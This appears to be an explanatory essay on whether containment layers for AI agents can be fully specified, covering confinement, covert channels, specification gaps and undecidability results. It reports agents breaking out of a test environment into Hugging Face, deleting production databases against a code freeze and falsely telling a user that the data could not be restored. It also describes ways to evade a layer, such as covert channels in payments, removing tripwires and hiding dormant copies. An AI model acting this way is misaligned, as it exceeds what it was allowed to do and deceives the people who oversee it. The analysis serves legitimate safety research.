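# Whether an external containment layer for an AI system can be fully specified

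## What a containment layer is and what it means to specify one

A containment layer is software, hardware or a procedure outside an AI model that the model's effects on the world must pass through. Examples include a sandbox that cuts a program off from the internet and a checker that stops any payment above a set limit. A layer's specification is a written statement of what it must allow and what it must stop. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can write a complete specification when the model is capable and can go wrong in many ways. They disagree partly over substance and partly because "complete" can mean different things.

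The models are optimised AI systems, meaning that training has adjusted them, over a very large number of small steps, to score well on some measure. Many now work as agents, which pursue a task over many steps through tools such as a web browser, a command line or a payment service. A search for high-scoring actions is not necessarily limited to those the developers had in mind. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) gives the example of a program that learns to play Super Mario Brothers for the highest possible score. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system about as able as a person at most mental tasks.) Human players have found bugs in the game that let them skip levels and even run their own code, and a program that explored the game thoroughly could use those bugs to raise its score, just as it uses running and jumping. A system's optimisation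 pressure is how hard it searches for the actions that score best.

Much work on AI safety changes the model itself, for instance by rewarding it for answers that people rate highly or adjusting its internal activity while it runs. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) sort safety methods by the part of the system they act on, and argue that every method acting on the model depends on learned behaviour that nobody can formally verify. A containment layer leaves the model unchanged. They compare it to a pressure relief valve, which opens at a set pressure whatever caused the pressure to rise. The comparison suits a layer made of fixed code, but it fits a layer containing a trained model less well, because that model's behaviour is also learned.

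### From confined programs to AI agents

The problem predates current AI systems. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on confidential data and be sure that it passed nothing back to the program's owner. He wanted a method that worked for any program. Confinement might well stop a program from working, but it had to make leaks impossible.

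Some leaks are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the owner can open later. Lampson also describes leaks through things that people wouldn't normally think of as messages. The program can encode data in the bill for its services, which the owner has to see. It can open and close a shared file in a pattern, while a second program keeps testing whether the file is free and reads one bit at a time. It can also vary how heavily it loads the machine, while a program running alongside measures the effect. Lampson called paths of this last kind, which nobody intended to carry information at all, covert channels.

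A program that keeps no memory between runs cannot leak information in any of these ways if it may not call on any other program. Lampson named this rule total isolation and called it "quite impractical", since even ordinary input and output call on the supervisor, the part of the operating system that runs everything else. Any looser rule means trusting the supervisor, which must then block every channel. To block leaks through the bill and the machine load, Lampson proposed that the customer fix both in advance and the supervisor make the program conform, if necessary by slowing it down or adding pointless disk accesses. Where that takes too many resources, the customer can settle for a limit on how much information gets through. Lampson thought the list of channels was long but finite and argued that blocking them was feasible, but he doubted that there was "any rigorous way of identifying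 every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity. His own list contained only the kinds he had been able to think of.

Around 2012, writers on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, took up the problem under the name "AI boxing". Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, defined an "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem" in answer to the philosopher David Chalmers, and offered a protocol that might delay harm rather than prevent it. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, studied an "Oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions, and found considerable difficulties even with that restriction. Lampson's program of 1973 leaked because its author had written it to leak, but a boxed AI looks for a way out itself, and might find one that its builders had never considered. Yampolskiy, in *The AI containment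 problem*, imagines a system that uses its processor's cooling fan to send Morse code.

The person reading the answers is also a channel. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played a boxed AI in a series of conversations and persuaded people playing its guards to let him out, even though they stood to lose money. Babcock and colleagues report that others repeated the result. By the time Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy published *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), the terms boxing, confinement and containment had become interchangeable. The three researchers regarded containment as a way to test dangerous systems, not as a lasting solution.

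The boxing papers described a sealed machine with a narrow channel for answers. Today's agents have accounts, passwords and tools because they would be of little use without them, so the layer has to handle many kinds of effect, and it sometimes fails. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in July that an agent running on OpenAI's models had left its test environment in pursuit of a cybersecurity benchmark and broken into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) said in September that AI companies could no longer guarantee that their agents would stay contained, and that researchers did not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

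### Kinds of layer

A boundary event is an effect that crosses from the system to the outside, such as a file write, a payment or a message. Containment proposals differ mainly in how they handle these events. Isolation seals the model off except for a narrow set of actions, so it cannot even request most boundary events. A gate is a fixed rule-checker that allows or blocks each action just before it takes effect. A judge is a trained model that estimates whether a text or an action breaks a rule, and it can be wrong. A gatekeeper uses a model of the world to predict an action's consequences before allowing it. (In the AI-boxing literature, "gatekeeper" instead means the human guard.) A pre-check, which is an older idea, is a procedure that reads a whole program or plan and decides, before it starts, whether it may run.

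Whatever mechanism it uses, a containment layer can follow an allowlist, which names the only actions permitted, or a denylist, which names the actions forbidden. If the model attempts something that nobody foresaw, a layer with an allowlist blocks it, while one with a denylist lets it through.

A judge can make two kinds of mistakes. A miss lets a forbidden action through, and a false block stops a permitted one. The judge typically computes a score for each action and flags the action if the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false blocks.

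### An assistant with three rules

A small example makes it easier to see what writing the rules involves. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, describes an assistant that can do two things for its user, send an email and transfer money, under three rules:

1. Never email personal data to a recipient who is not on the approved list.
2. Never let the transfers to any one recipient exceed a set cap within a day.
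3. Once the user revokes access, send nothing further.

A person would understand all three without difficulty. A machine can check some of the words and not others.

For the first rule, the layer can detect that the assistant is calling the email tool, read the address and look it up on the list, but it cannot look up whether the message contains personal data. A search for number patterns will find a phone number but will miss "the tenant above the bakery starts chemotherapy on Monday", which could identify someone without a name or number. Ray therefore leaves this part of the rule to a judge.

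The cap is arithmetic. For each recipient *k* and day *w* the layer keeps a running total, spent(*k*, *w*), and it allows a transfer of amount *v* only if

spent(*k*, *w*) + *v* ≤ *c*,

where *c* is the cap. If the cap is £500 and £450 has already gone to a recipient that day, a transfer of £50 passes and one of £60 does not. Two words still need care. "Recipient" can only mean an identifier such as an account number, so a person with two accounts counts as two recipients. "Day" needs a clock, and if the assistant could reset the clock it could reset the total. Ray therefore stipulates a trusted one. The clock then belongs to the trusted base: the parts that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold and that the proof does not cover. Lampson's supervisor had the same standing.

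For the third rule, the layer has to store whether the user has revoked access. This is easy if the user revokes access by pressing a button, but if they type "I think that's enough for now", a person or a program has to interpret the sentence. "Send" is also ambiguous, since people send both emails and money, and the specification has to define which it covers. Ray counts the second and third rules as ones a machine can check exactly, which is right once someone has made these choices. But the choices are part of the specification, and the plain English version leaves them open.

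All three rules are prohibitions, which have the form "never do X". The defining feature of a prohibition is that every breach happens at a definite moment. If a sequence of actions breaks the rule, some finite opening part of the sequence has already broken it, and nothing the assistant does later can undo the breach. For example, a transfer that takes the day's total past £500 breaks the cap permanently.

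A duty, by contrast, has the form "eventually do Y", and no finite record can show that it has been broken. In Ray's example, a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. If a payment went out a week ago and no confirmation has followed, the assistant has not yet broken the rule, because the confirmation may come tomorrow, and the same will be true next week. A deadline would set a definite moment of failure, but a layer that can only block actions still couldn't produce the confirmation.

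Secrecy rules are a third form. They require that what is published not depend on Z. Lampson's confinement problem is of this kind, with the customer's data as Z and everything outsiders can observe as what is published. No single record, however long, is enough to show a breach. A bill for £10.01 is a leak only if it would have been £10.02 had the customer's data been different, and establishing that requires comparing two runs, at least one of which never took place. Ray's first rule sounds like a secrecy rule but is weaker, because it forbids certain emails without requiring that everything else the assistant does be independent of the personal data it has seen.

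### Exact, sound and adequate

A layer is exact if it allows everything its rules permit and nothing they forbid. It is sound if it allows nothing they forbid, even if it also blocks some things they permit. The rules are adequate if they match what people want prevented. "Fully specified" can mean any of these, so a claim that containment can or cannot be fully specified is hard to assess without knowing which meaning is intended.

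Soundness by itself is cheap. A layer that blocks every action is sound for any set of prohibitions, and Lampson's total isolation comes close to being that layer. The price is usefulness. Ray adds the missing half under the name of transparency: a transparent gate never blocks or alters anything in a sequence of actions that complies with the rules. A gate that is both sound and transparent is exact. (Ray's word is "effective".)

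Suppose a layer enforces the £500 cap without error, and the assistant sends £500 to each of forty recipients. Every transfer complies, and £20,000 leaves the account. The layer is exact, and therefore sound, but it is inadequate if the user set the cap to protect their savings. Harmful conduct that the written rules do not forbid is a specification gap. A second cap on the account as a whole would easily close this one, but other gaps are harder to see. For example, the assistant may not email a phone number to a stranger, but it could encode the digits in the pence of a series of small transfers to that stranger. None of the three rules forbids hiding information in payments, which is similar to hiding it in a bill, as in Lampson's example.

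Even if the rule about personal data states just what the user wants, a layer may not enforce it exactly. The layer could block all email to anyone off the approved list. This is sound, because no personal data then reaches a stranger by email, but it is not exact, because it also blocks a message asking a restaurant for a table. If a judge replaces the blanket ban, the message to the restaurant usually gets through, but occasionally the sentence about the tenant does too, so the layer is neither sound nor exact.

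Proof can help with soundness and exactness, but it helps much less with adequacy because it takes the written rules as its starting point. Ray states that "certified" in the paper does not mean "universal semantic safety". Moon and Varshney go further and put the written policy in the trusted base, together with the proof-checking software and the assumption that every effect passes through the layer. On their account, a layer can fail because its policy does not capture what its writers intended, even though the proof is valid.

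Moon and Varshney found a case of this in their own work. They had language models write formal specifications for two agents built on PocketFlow, a small framework for assembling agents. They then verified the results with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The models worked from a fixed template of things to keep track of. One of the agents, which retrieved documents to answer questions, had effects that the template had no entry for. In the runs where the specification-writing model could see the agent's code, it left the nearest entry blank. The safety rule about that entry then held automatically, just as "every file on this list is harmless" is true of an empty list. The specification passed Dafny's proof check and three further checks that Moon and Varshney had designed to catch poor specifications, although the effects went unmonitored.

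The proposed remedy is a further check that each safety rule has something to apply to. This should catch empty rules, but it would not detect missing ones. Finding those would require knowing the failure surface, meaning all the ways the system and its surroundings can produce harm.

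## How much the rules would have to cover

A rule about boundary events can stop a harm only if the harm can be detected from those events. The assistant in Ray's example, which sends emails and transfers money, can cause harm in at least six ways, some of them obvious from the events and others impossible to detect from them.

### Routes to harm

In the easiest case, a single action does the harm and its own details reveal it. A £5,000 transfer breaks the £500 cap regardless of context, and a gate can stop it. Other single actions are harmful because of facts that their details don't include. A £480 transfer to a roofer looks the same whether or not the roofer has done the work. The layer can apply a rule about finished work only if somebody tells it whether the work is finished, and often no system records that.

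A series of actions can do harm even if each one alone is harmless. The cap handles one such series by adding up the day's transfers to each recipient. This works if the writer of the rule chose the right quantity to add up and the right period. Under the current rule, the assistant can send a recipient £500 just before midnight and another £500 just after. A user who runs two assistants, each behind its own layer, in effect has two caps. A further prohibition would deal with either problem, but someone would have to notice the problem first.

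It is harder to write rules for text that people act on. Suppose the assistant tells its user that a genuine bill is a scam, and the user doesn't pay it. The only boundary event is the message, and the harm comes from what the user does next. A rule against messages that lead people into harmful mistakes would depend on whether the message is true and how the user will interpret it, and the layer can't get either from the event. The layer could restrict the assistant to answering yes or no, but a false "yes" would still get through.

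Hidden channels call for a secrecy rule rather than a prohibition, and patching them one at a time is less effective than it looks. Allowing only whole-pound payments would stop the assistant from hiding digits in the pence, but the assistant could still hide information in the pounds. There are 500 whole-pound amounts from £1 to £500, so four payments on four days can encode any ten-digit phone number (500⁴ is about 62 billion, and there are 10 billion such numbers). Fixing the amounts and dates in advance, as Lampson proposed for the bill, would close this channel but leave the assistant with no decisions to make about payments.

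The assistant could also get around the rules through faults in the layer. If it can edit the file that lists approved recipients, it can approve anyone, but an ordinary rule against writing to that file solves this. No rule about boundary events can protect against a bug in the code that applies the rules, or against an effect that bypasses the layer altogether. The trusted base has to protect against these. Babcock and colleagues expected a capable system to look for such openings. It might remove the tripwires meant to catch it, or hide dormant copies of itself in device firmware.

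Finally, an action that the rules allow can become harmful when the surroundings change. For example, a thief might take over an approved recipient's email account, or an email provider might start copying all messages to a shared archive. The user can make each approval expire after a month, which limits how long an outdated one does damage, but the layer still cannot account for a change unless someone reports it.

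Closing one of these routes may do little to reduce the overall risk. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make this point about much larger catastrophes. They argue that blocking a necessary step lowers the risk from one pathway, but that a claim about overall risk must also account for alternative pathways and for weaknesses that several pathways share. In the example, the approved list is a shared weakness because an error in it affects every email.

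### Why the list of failures has no natural end

Each route contains many particular failures, and people have long argued that nobody could list them all. Writers in artificial intelligence, in philosophy and law, and in economics have made this argument separately.

Artificial intelligence has its own version of this problem, called the qualification problem. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, described it in the late 1970s, when he was trying to write down in logic the conditions under which an action succeeds. To cross a river in a rowing boat, for example, one needs oars that are unbroken and fit the rowlocks. One can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply and still not have listed them all. McCarthy's remedy was a form of reasoning in which one assumes that the only obstacles are the known ones, and withdraws the conclusion if another turns up.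 This suits a planner, which can change its plan, but it suits a containment layer less well, because an action such as a payment may already have gone through by the time an unlisted obstacle turns up.

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann found a similar problem in individual words. In 1945 he argued that most concepts about the world have an "open texture", meaning that however carefully we define one, a case may come up that the definition doesn't settle. For example, we have no ready answer to whether an animal that looked like a cat but grew to a gigantic size would still be a cat, because we never needed one. "Personal data" is open in the same way. We could define it with a list of names, addresses and medical facts, but once somebody shows that software can identify people from their writing style, any email that quotes a friend might qualify too.

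H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into legal theory in *The Concept of Law* (1961), using a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers an electric toy car. Hart's two reasons were that lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and that they have not settled what they want in the cases they did not foresee. Until the toy car arrives, nobody has weighed the children's fun against the quiet of the park. The second reason is more troublesome for anyone writing a specification, because even with better foresight, someone would still have to decide what the rule should cover.

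Hart still considered rules useful, because most cases are plain and officials can decide the rest as they arise. A gate has no official to decide the unclear cases. It compares strings and numbers, so it always returns a result, but that result only reflects where a programmer happened to draw the line.

Economists and lawyers have studied the same difficulty in contracts, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies their work to AI. A complete contract would state what follows from every action in every state of the world. Real contracts fall short because the parties cannot imagine every state, and because drafting and enforcement take time and money. Some facts are also "non-contractible", meaning the enforcer could not observe or verify them even if the contract mentioned them. The unfinished roof in the earlier example is non-contractible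 for a layer that monitors only payments. Even a contract that looks complete, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, omits what the parties would want if a hurricane destroyed the crop.

Human contracts work despite their gaps because courts, customs and conscience help fill them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot that earns a reward for moving boxes across a room with a worker who earns a fee for it. Neither the reward nor the fee depends on keeping vases intact. When a vase is in the way, the robot knocks it over, but the worker walks round it because courts, customs and conscience all imply a term against breaking things. A general rule against disturbing the surroundings would not be enough either, because nobody would mind a broken vase if the boxes held equipment that injured patients urgently needed.

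Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They were writing about reward functions, which define what a system aims for. A containment layer is easier to specify in one respect, because it only needs to rule things out. It is harder in another, because a fixed gate can apply only the rules written into it, whereas Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield hope for AI that can consult human norms to fill the gaps in its instructions.

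None of these arguments is a proof, and their strength depends on how open the setting is. A designer can list every legal move in chess and nearly every rule of a payment ledger, but nowhere near every circumstance in which a payment is a bad idea.

### What engineers mean by a complete specification

Safety engineers have long had to decide when a specification is complete enough to build from. Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues set out criteria for finding errors in the requirements of software that runs physical equipment in *Software requirements analysis for real-time process-control systems* (1991). They described the software only by behaviour visible from outside, much as a containment layer deals only with boundary events. By the time Leveson published *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems* (2000), the list had grown from 26 criteria to nearly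 60, and engineers had used it on radar systems and a space station module.

Several of the criteria are precise enough for a machine to check. The software must have a defined response to every input in every state, and to the absence of an input for a given time. The conditions for leaving a state must together cover every case. *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems*, by Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues, presents the same ideas as plain questions, the first of which is whether the requirements specify a response to out-of-range values for every input.

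That question reveals a flaw in the payment cap, whose formula doesn't require the amount of a transfer to be positive. If nothing has been spent yet, a request to transfer −£200 passes. If the layer adds it to the running total without waiting for the bank to reject it, the total falls to −£200 and the assistant can then send £700. A reviewer could find this flaw without knowing anything about AI or imagining how agents might misbehave.

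Completeness of this kind is achievable, but only for the inputs the designers defined. Leveson warns that the criteria do not guarantee that designers have stated all their assumptions about the environment. She thinks absolute completeness is probably unattainable for most specifications, since the only complete specification of a thing would be the thing itself. Her standard is sufficient completeness, meaning that the document must distinguish wanted systems from unwanted ones in the respects that the designers and customers care about. For safety, those respects can come from a hazard analysis, which studies how the system could do harm. Designers therefore still face the open-ended list, but at an earlier stage of the work.

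Leveson writes that accidents involving computers usually come from flawed requirements, not coding errors. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) studied 34 incidents involving control systems. Inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44% of them, and changes made after the system entered service accounted for another 20%, according to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*. The analysis dates from 1995, but HSE maintained in *Out of control* (2003) that the findings still applied.

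Prokop's more recent NASA study, *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, covers 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023, most of them in aerospace. In 40% of the incidents, extra code for an unanticipated situation or missing requirement would have averted the problem. Traditional programming errors accounted for only 16%. In one case, F-22 fighters had software trouble at the International Date Line on their first deployment in 2007. Prokop doubts it was reasonable to expect a written requirement to consider the date line, and suggests that a realistic test flight might have caught the problem sooner.

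These samples are small and include only incidents serious enough for someone to document, and Prokop calls some of the categories subjective. They also support the engineers as much as the pessimists. Prokop classed only 16% of the incidents as "unknown-unknowns", which nobody could have discovered in advance with reasonable effort, so such effort could have revealed more than half of the missing code.

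A partial list can itself do harm. Leveson describes experiments in which people who solved problems using an incomplete diagram did worse than people who had no diagram. In one, which used diagrams of possible faults, experts overlooked the missing branches just as novices did, although the experts could be expected to know about them. A long, tidy denylist may likewise lead its reviewers to overlook what it omits.

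### Listing what is safe instead

The main reply to this argument is that a layer does not have to list any failures. A denylist leaves no specification gap only if it contains every harmful action. An allowlist leaves none as long as it contains no harmful action, and its writer can check this by going through the list, however many harmful actions exist and however strange they are. The writer can leave out any action they are unsure about, but the layer will then falsely block those that are harmless.

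This reply is strong for new kinds of action. Suppose a forged email tells the assistant that the roofer has changed banks. The new account is not on the user's list of approved payees, so the payment fails even if nobody anticipated the forgery. The same list would stop the assistant from buying cryptocurrency or hiring a stranger.

The allowlist is weaker against the wrong use of a permitted action. For example, the assistant may misread a reminder and pay the roofer £480 for an invoice that the user settled last week. The layer would allow the payment because the roofer's real account is on the list and the amount is under the cap. *H* is not fixed, since whether "pay the roofer £480" belongs to it depends on what the user owes, what they have already paid and whether the roof still leaks. An allowlist entry is safe only if the action is harmless in all the circumstances in which the layer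 would allow it, and McCarthy could not finish listing those circumstances. The user can add a condition that no invoice number may appear twice, but that would not stop the assistant from paying a new invoice for a half-finished job.

In the extreme case, the user approves each payment personally, so the list has one entry at a time. The layer is then only as reliable as the user's judgement, which the assistant's messages can influence.

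Even so, an allowlist with a cap limits how much the user can lose. If there are six approved payees and each can receive at most £500 per calendar day, no more than £3,000 can leave the account in a day, whatever the cause. Nobody has to predict what might go wrong, provided the layer works and checks every payment. The rules are adequate if the user only wants to keep losses within that limit. But this approach requires harm that comes in countable amounts, and some permitted actions can destroy everything at once.

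### Damage done with permission

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes anything, but the agent deleted the production database, which held the live data. The agent had the access it needed to do this, and the freeze was an instruction to the model that nothing outside the model enforced.

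The deletion exposed two missing rules, one barring an agent doing development work from changing live data and another blocking all changes during a freeze. Both are simple prohibitions on boundary events. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded within days. The Stack quotes him as saying that the company had begun to separate development and production databases automatically, "to prevent this categorically". Fortune (2025) adds that Replit improved its system for restoring earlier versions and developed a planning-only mode. This mode is in effect a very short allowlist, since users can discuss changes in it without putting live code at risk.

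Separation can rule out the accident as Masad described it, if the agent has no means of reaching the live database. It does not cover cases where the user wants a change made to live data and the change is wrong. It also would not have stopped the agent from giving false advice. Fortune reports that the agent told Lemkin he could not restore the data, and that he then recovered it himself. SaaStr attributes the false advice partly to the agent's lack of access to Replit's documentation on backups. If Lemkin had believed the advice and given up, it would have caused the lasting damage.

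A year later the rule about live data was well known, but agents were still destroying live data. In July, Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reported that an agent running on Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live system for a test one and wiped its database. Backups restored only part of the data, and Antipov drew a lesson about the consequences of unrestricted access rights. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a case from October, in which an agent with access to a production server reportedly erased the finished edit of a Swedish reality show's upcoming season. Replit's fix applied only to its own product, so other users and companies still had to write the rule themselves.

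These cases are weak evidence that the ways an agent can fail are unknowable, because an engineer with a checklist would have asked what the agent could delete and whether a copy existed beyond its reach. But they show that an agent's permissions can differ greatly from what the owner meant to allow, even when the harm is one of the first anyone would think of.

### The claim that control must fall behind

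Remmelt Ellen, who organises research on the limits of control, and his mentor Forrest Landry make a much stronger claim, that no controller could ever cover enough. The discussion under Ellen's essay *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable* gives roughly this argument. Control is a feedback loop in which a controller senses the world, computes what to do and acts to correct errors. Each step has limited capacity, so the loop can deal with only a small part of what a complex system does to its surroundings. If the system also learns and makes its own replacement parts, a kind of evolution begins, in which side effects that happen to help the parts survive and multiply will persist without anyone intending them. This evolution works through all the system's physical effects, while control works through only a few, a difference Ellen calls "a fundamental inequality". Ellen and Landry conclude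 that, in the long run, the machinery will change the environment to suit itself and people will not survive the changes.

*Limits to Control* restricts its claim to "fully autonomous AI", which keeps learning and maintains its own components without any help from people. For such AI, it claims that every form of control would fail, including an external containment layer and the system's own efforts to remain safe.

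In *Formalize the hashiness model of AGI uncontainability*, Ellen sought collaborators to construct a theorem showing that AGI cannot be contained, with the help of the researcher Anders Sandberg. According to the page, no theorem in mathematical notation yet established this result. Sandberg suggested a toy model in which simple functions stand in for the AI and for the system that keeps it aligned. The functions vary in complexity and in "hashiness", meaning how thoroughly they mix the information they receive. The aim is to find when a controller can no longer keep a well-mixed output within the desired set.

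Critics have focused on the step from limited control to insufficient control. A commenter named Mitchell told Ellen that whether an intelligent system can manage its own side effects seems to depend on the mind and the world it is in, with some succeeding and others failing. Ellen replied again that the control needed is always greater than the control available. In the comments on *What if alignment is not enough*, an essay that summarises the argument, several people also identified this premise as the crux. One objected that small errors need not build up, because engineers run complicated systems with very low failure rates and spend extra resources on backups. Ellen agreed about the engineers but replied that redundancy works where the code isn't constantly changing, as it would be in a system that keeps learning. Another defender of the argument pointed to the Boeing aircraft that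 lost a door in flight despite layers of inspection.

The Boeing example shows that control sometimes fails, which nobody disputes, but not that it must fail. Showing that would require comparing two quantities that nobody knows how to measure. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control. They concede that neither capability nor control has an agreed measure, and that even a widening gap would not by itself prove control inadequate.

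The argument also assumes that controlling something means modelling it in enough detail. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* similarly defines complete control as full predictability of an AI's actions and total adherence to safety requirements. But a containment layer can enforce a payment cap without predicting anything, because it only has to add up transfers. The evolutionary part of the argument barely applies to today's agents, since they do not build their own hardware. The limits on modelling do matter for these agents, but mainly when a rule concerns the consequences of events rather than the events themselves.

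## Deciding in advance whether a program is safe

A pre-check applies the layer's rules before a program starts. This matters in practice because many AI agents write programs and then run them. Suppose the assistant from the earlier example writes a script to pay the user's bills, and a pre-check has to decide whether the script could ever exceed the £500 daily cap on transfers to one recipient. No procedure can answer this kind of question correctly for every program, even when the rule is precise and the procedure can read every line of code.

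### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The proof starts from the halting problem, the simpler question of whether a program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can answer this question correctly, in a finite time, for every program and every input.

The usual proof assumes that such a procedure, *H*, exists and uses it to build a program, *G*, that *H* gets wrong. *G* takes the text of any program as input and uses *H* to determine whether that program would halt if given its own text. *G* then does the opposite, looping forever if *H* answers "halts" and stopping if *H* answers "runs forever". So when *G* is given its own text, it does the opposite of what *H* predicts it will do. *H* is wrong whichever answer it gives, so it cannot exist.

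Running a program can confirm that it halts, but not that it never halts, because after a million steps it may still stop on the next one. No method can confirm this for every program that never halts. If one could, we could apply it while also running the program, and eventually either the program would stop or the method would confirm that it never will. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

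In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice generalized the halting result. He proved that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text. For example, a machine can easily decide whether a program's description has at most 100 states, as Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. But whether a script ever breaks the payment cap depends on what it does, so the theorem applies.

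These results don't depend on self-referential programs like *G*. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) derives both from the fact that no procedure can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Without referring to itself, a script could try one set of whole numbers after another in such an equation and make a forbidden transfer if it ever found a solution. To decide whether the script is safe, the pre-check would have to determine whether the equation has a solution.

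### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to AI. Their proof has four steps:

1. Suppose there is a procedure Harm(*R*, *D*) that takes any program *R* and any input *D* and always reports correctly, in a finite time, whether running *R* on *D* would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*, and build a program called HaltHarm. It first runs *T* on *I* in isolation, so that this part can't hurt anyone, and then carries out an action known to be harmful.
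3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful action only if *T* stops. It therefore causes harm if *T* halts on *I*, and otherwise causes none.
4. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would reveal whether *T* halts on *I*, whatever *T* and *I* are. Turing proved that no procedure can do this, so Harm cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that someone has already written a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a programming language, so their proof does not depend on harm being hard to define. They need only one harmful action that the program can take, such as a single transfer over the cap. The obstacle is therefore separate from the problem of listing every possible failure. Even if a rule is adequate, there may be no pre-check that applies it exactly.

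Getting from this theorem to the claim that containment is impossible requires three premises. First, the pre-check has to handle arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues justify this by assuming that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program on any input that the state of the world might supply. Second, programs can run for an unlimited time. Third, the pre-check has to return a correct verdict on each program, because they call a machine containable only if some strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise".

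That last condition requires the pre-check to be exact. The theorem still allows a pre-check that is sound but not exact. For example, if scripts can make payments only through one instruction, a pre-check that rejects every script containing that instruction will block every forbidden payment, but it will also reject every script that pays bills correctly.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained*, the 2016 preprint by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, concluded that "such containment" was impossible in principle. The published version narrowed this to "total containment" and added that approximate methods would at best leave an arbitrarily small but nonzero error rate. Those errors could all be safe programs blocked by mistake, which would make a system less useful but not less safe.

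### Particular programs and programs that always stop

In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk objected to the first premise, arguing that engineers need to judge particular programs, not arbitrary ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Even Yampolskiy, who argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI, grants in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that engineers can fully verify a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe.

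Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this objection, writing that restricting the programs would make a superintelligence useless for problems such as epidemics and poverty. CSER replies that those problems are not arbitrary, so engineers could build a system that tackles them without running arbitrary subroutines. Neither side measures how much such a restriction would reduce a system's abilities. CSER concedes that complex programs may remain unpredictable in practice.

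The original paper's example of busy beavers gives some support to both sides. A busy beaver is a very simple program that writes as many symbols as any program of its size can before stopping. No general procedure can identify busy beavers. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote the paper, nobody had been able to show whether about 40 programs with just five internal states stop. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all of them with a computer-checked proof. People can therefore work out whether particular programs stop even where no general method exists, but doing so for these tiny programs took decades.

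CSER's reply works best when the person writing the program wants others to be able to verify it, because engineers can then choose simple structures and avoid anything that would make a proof difficult. When an agent writes the programs, they come from the system that the layer is meant to contain, and nobody has selected them for being easy to check. The layer can still enforce simplicity by rejecting any program it cannot verify, but then it will not judge every program correctly.

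In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose dropping the premise of unlimited running time. A typical neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar operations for each input, so it always halts. If its inputs are *L* bits long, a checker could in principle try all 2^*L* of them and test every output. But there are about 10^2408 possible prompts of 1,000 characters at eight bits each, far too many for anyone to check.

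The guarantee also no longer holds when the network runs in a loop. An agent calls its model repeatedly until the model produces a stop signal, which it may never do. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the system into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They acknowledge that halting makes a system's safety decidable but does not make the system safe. They would rather build systems from parts already proved safe, or test each output as it appears and replace any that fails. Testing outputs takes much less computation than trying every input, but safety is then no longer decided before the program runs.

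Gumbau Mezquita objects that limiting hardware and running time only makes it possible to check systems one at a time. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can confirm every statement that holds for all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a general AI would need a guarantee that broad, since it might rewrite itself into any of a vast range of systems. A developer could avoid needing such a guarantee by checking each new version before it runs. Whether this is practical depends on how much time and computing power each check takes.

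### What evidence can confirm

A pre-check that cannot always reach a verdict might still collect evidence for the verdicts it does reach. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) works out the limits of this approach. An assistant writes programs and submits them to a pre-check, called a gatekeeper, which can read the code and run it for any length of time. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones. Every entry needs a certificate, meaning a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check in a finite time, but the search for a certificate may never end.

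Pérez-Acle studies one rule of each form: a prohibition (never open the safe), a secrecy rule (publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program holds) and a duty (eventually answer every request). For each rule, Pérez-Acle asks whether a rulebook can certify every program that breaks it, and whether a rulebook can certify every program that keeps it.

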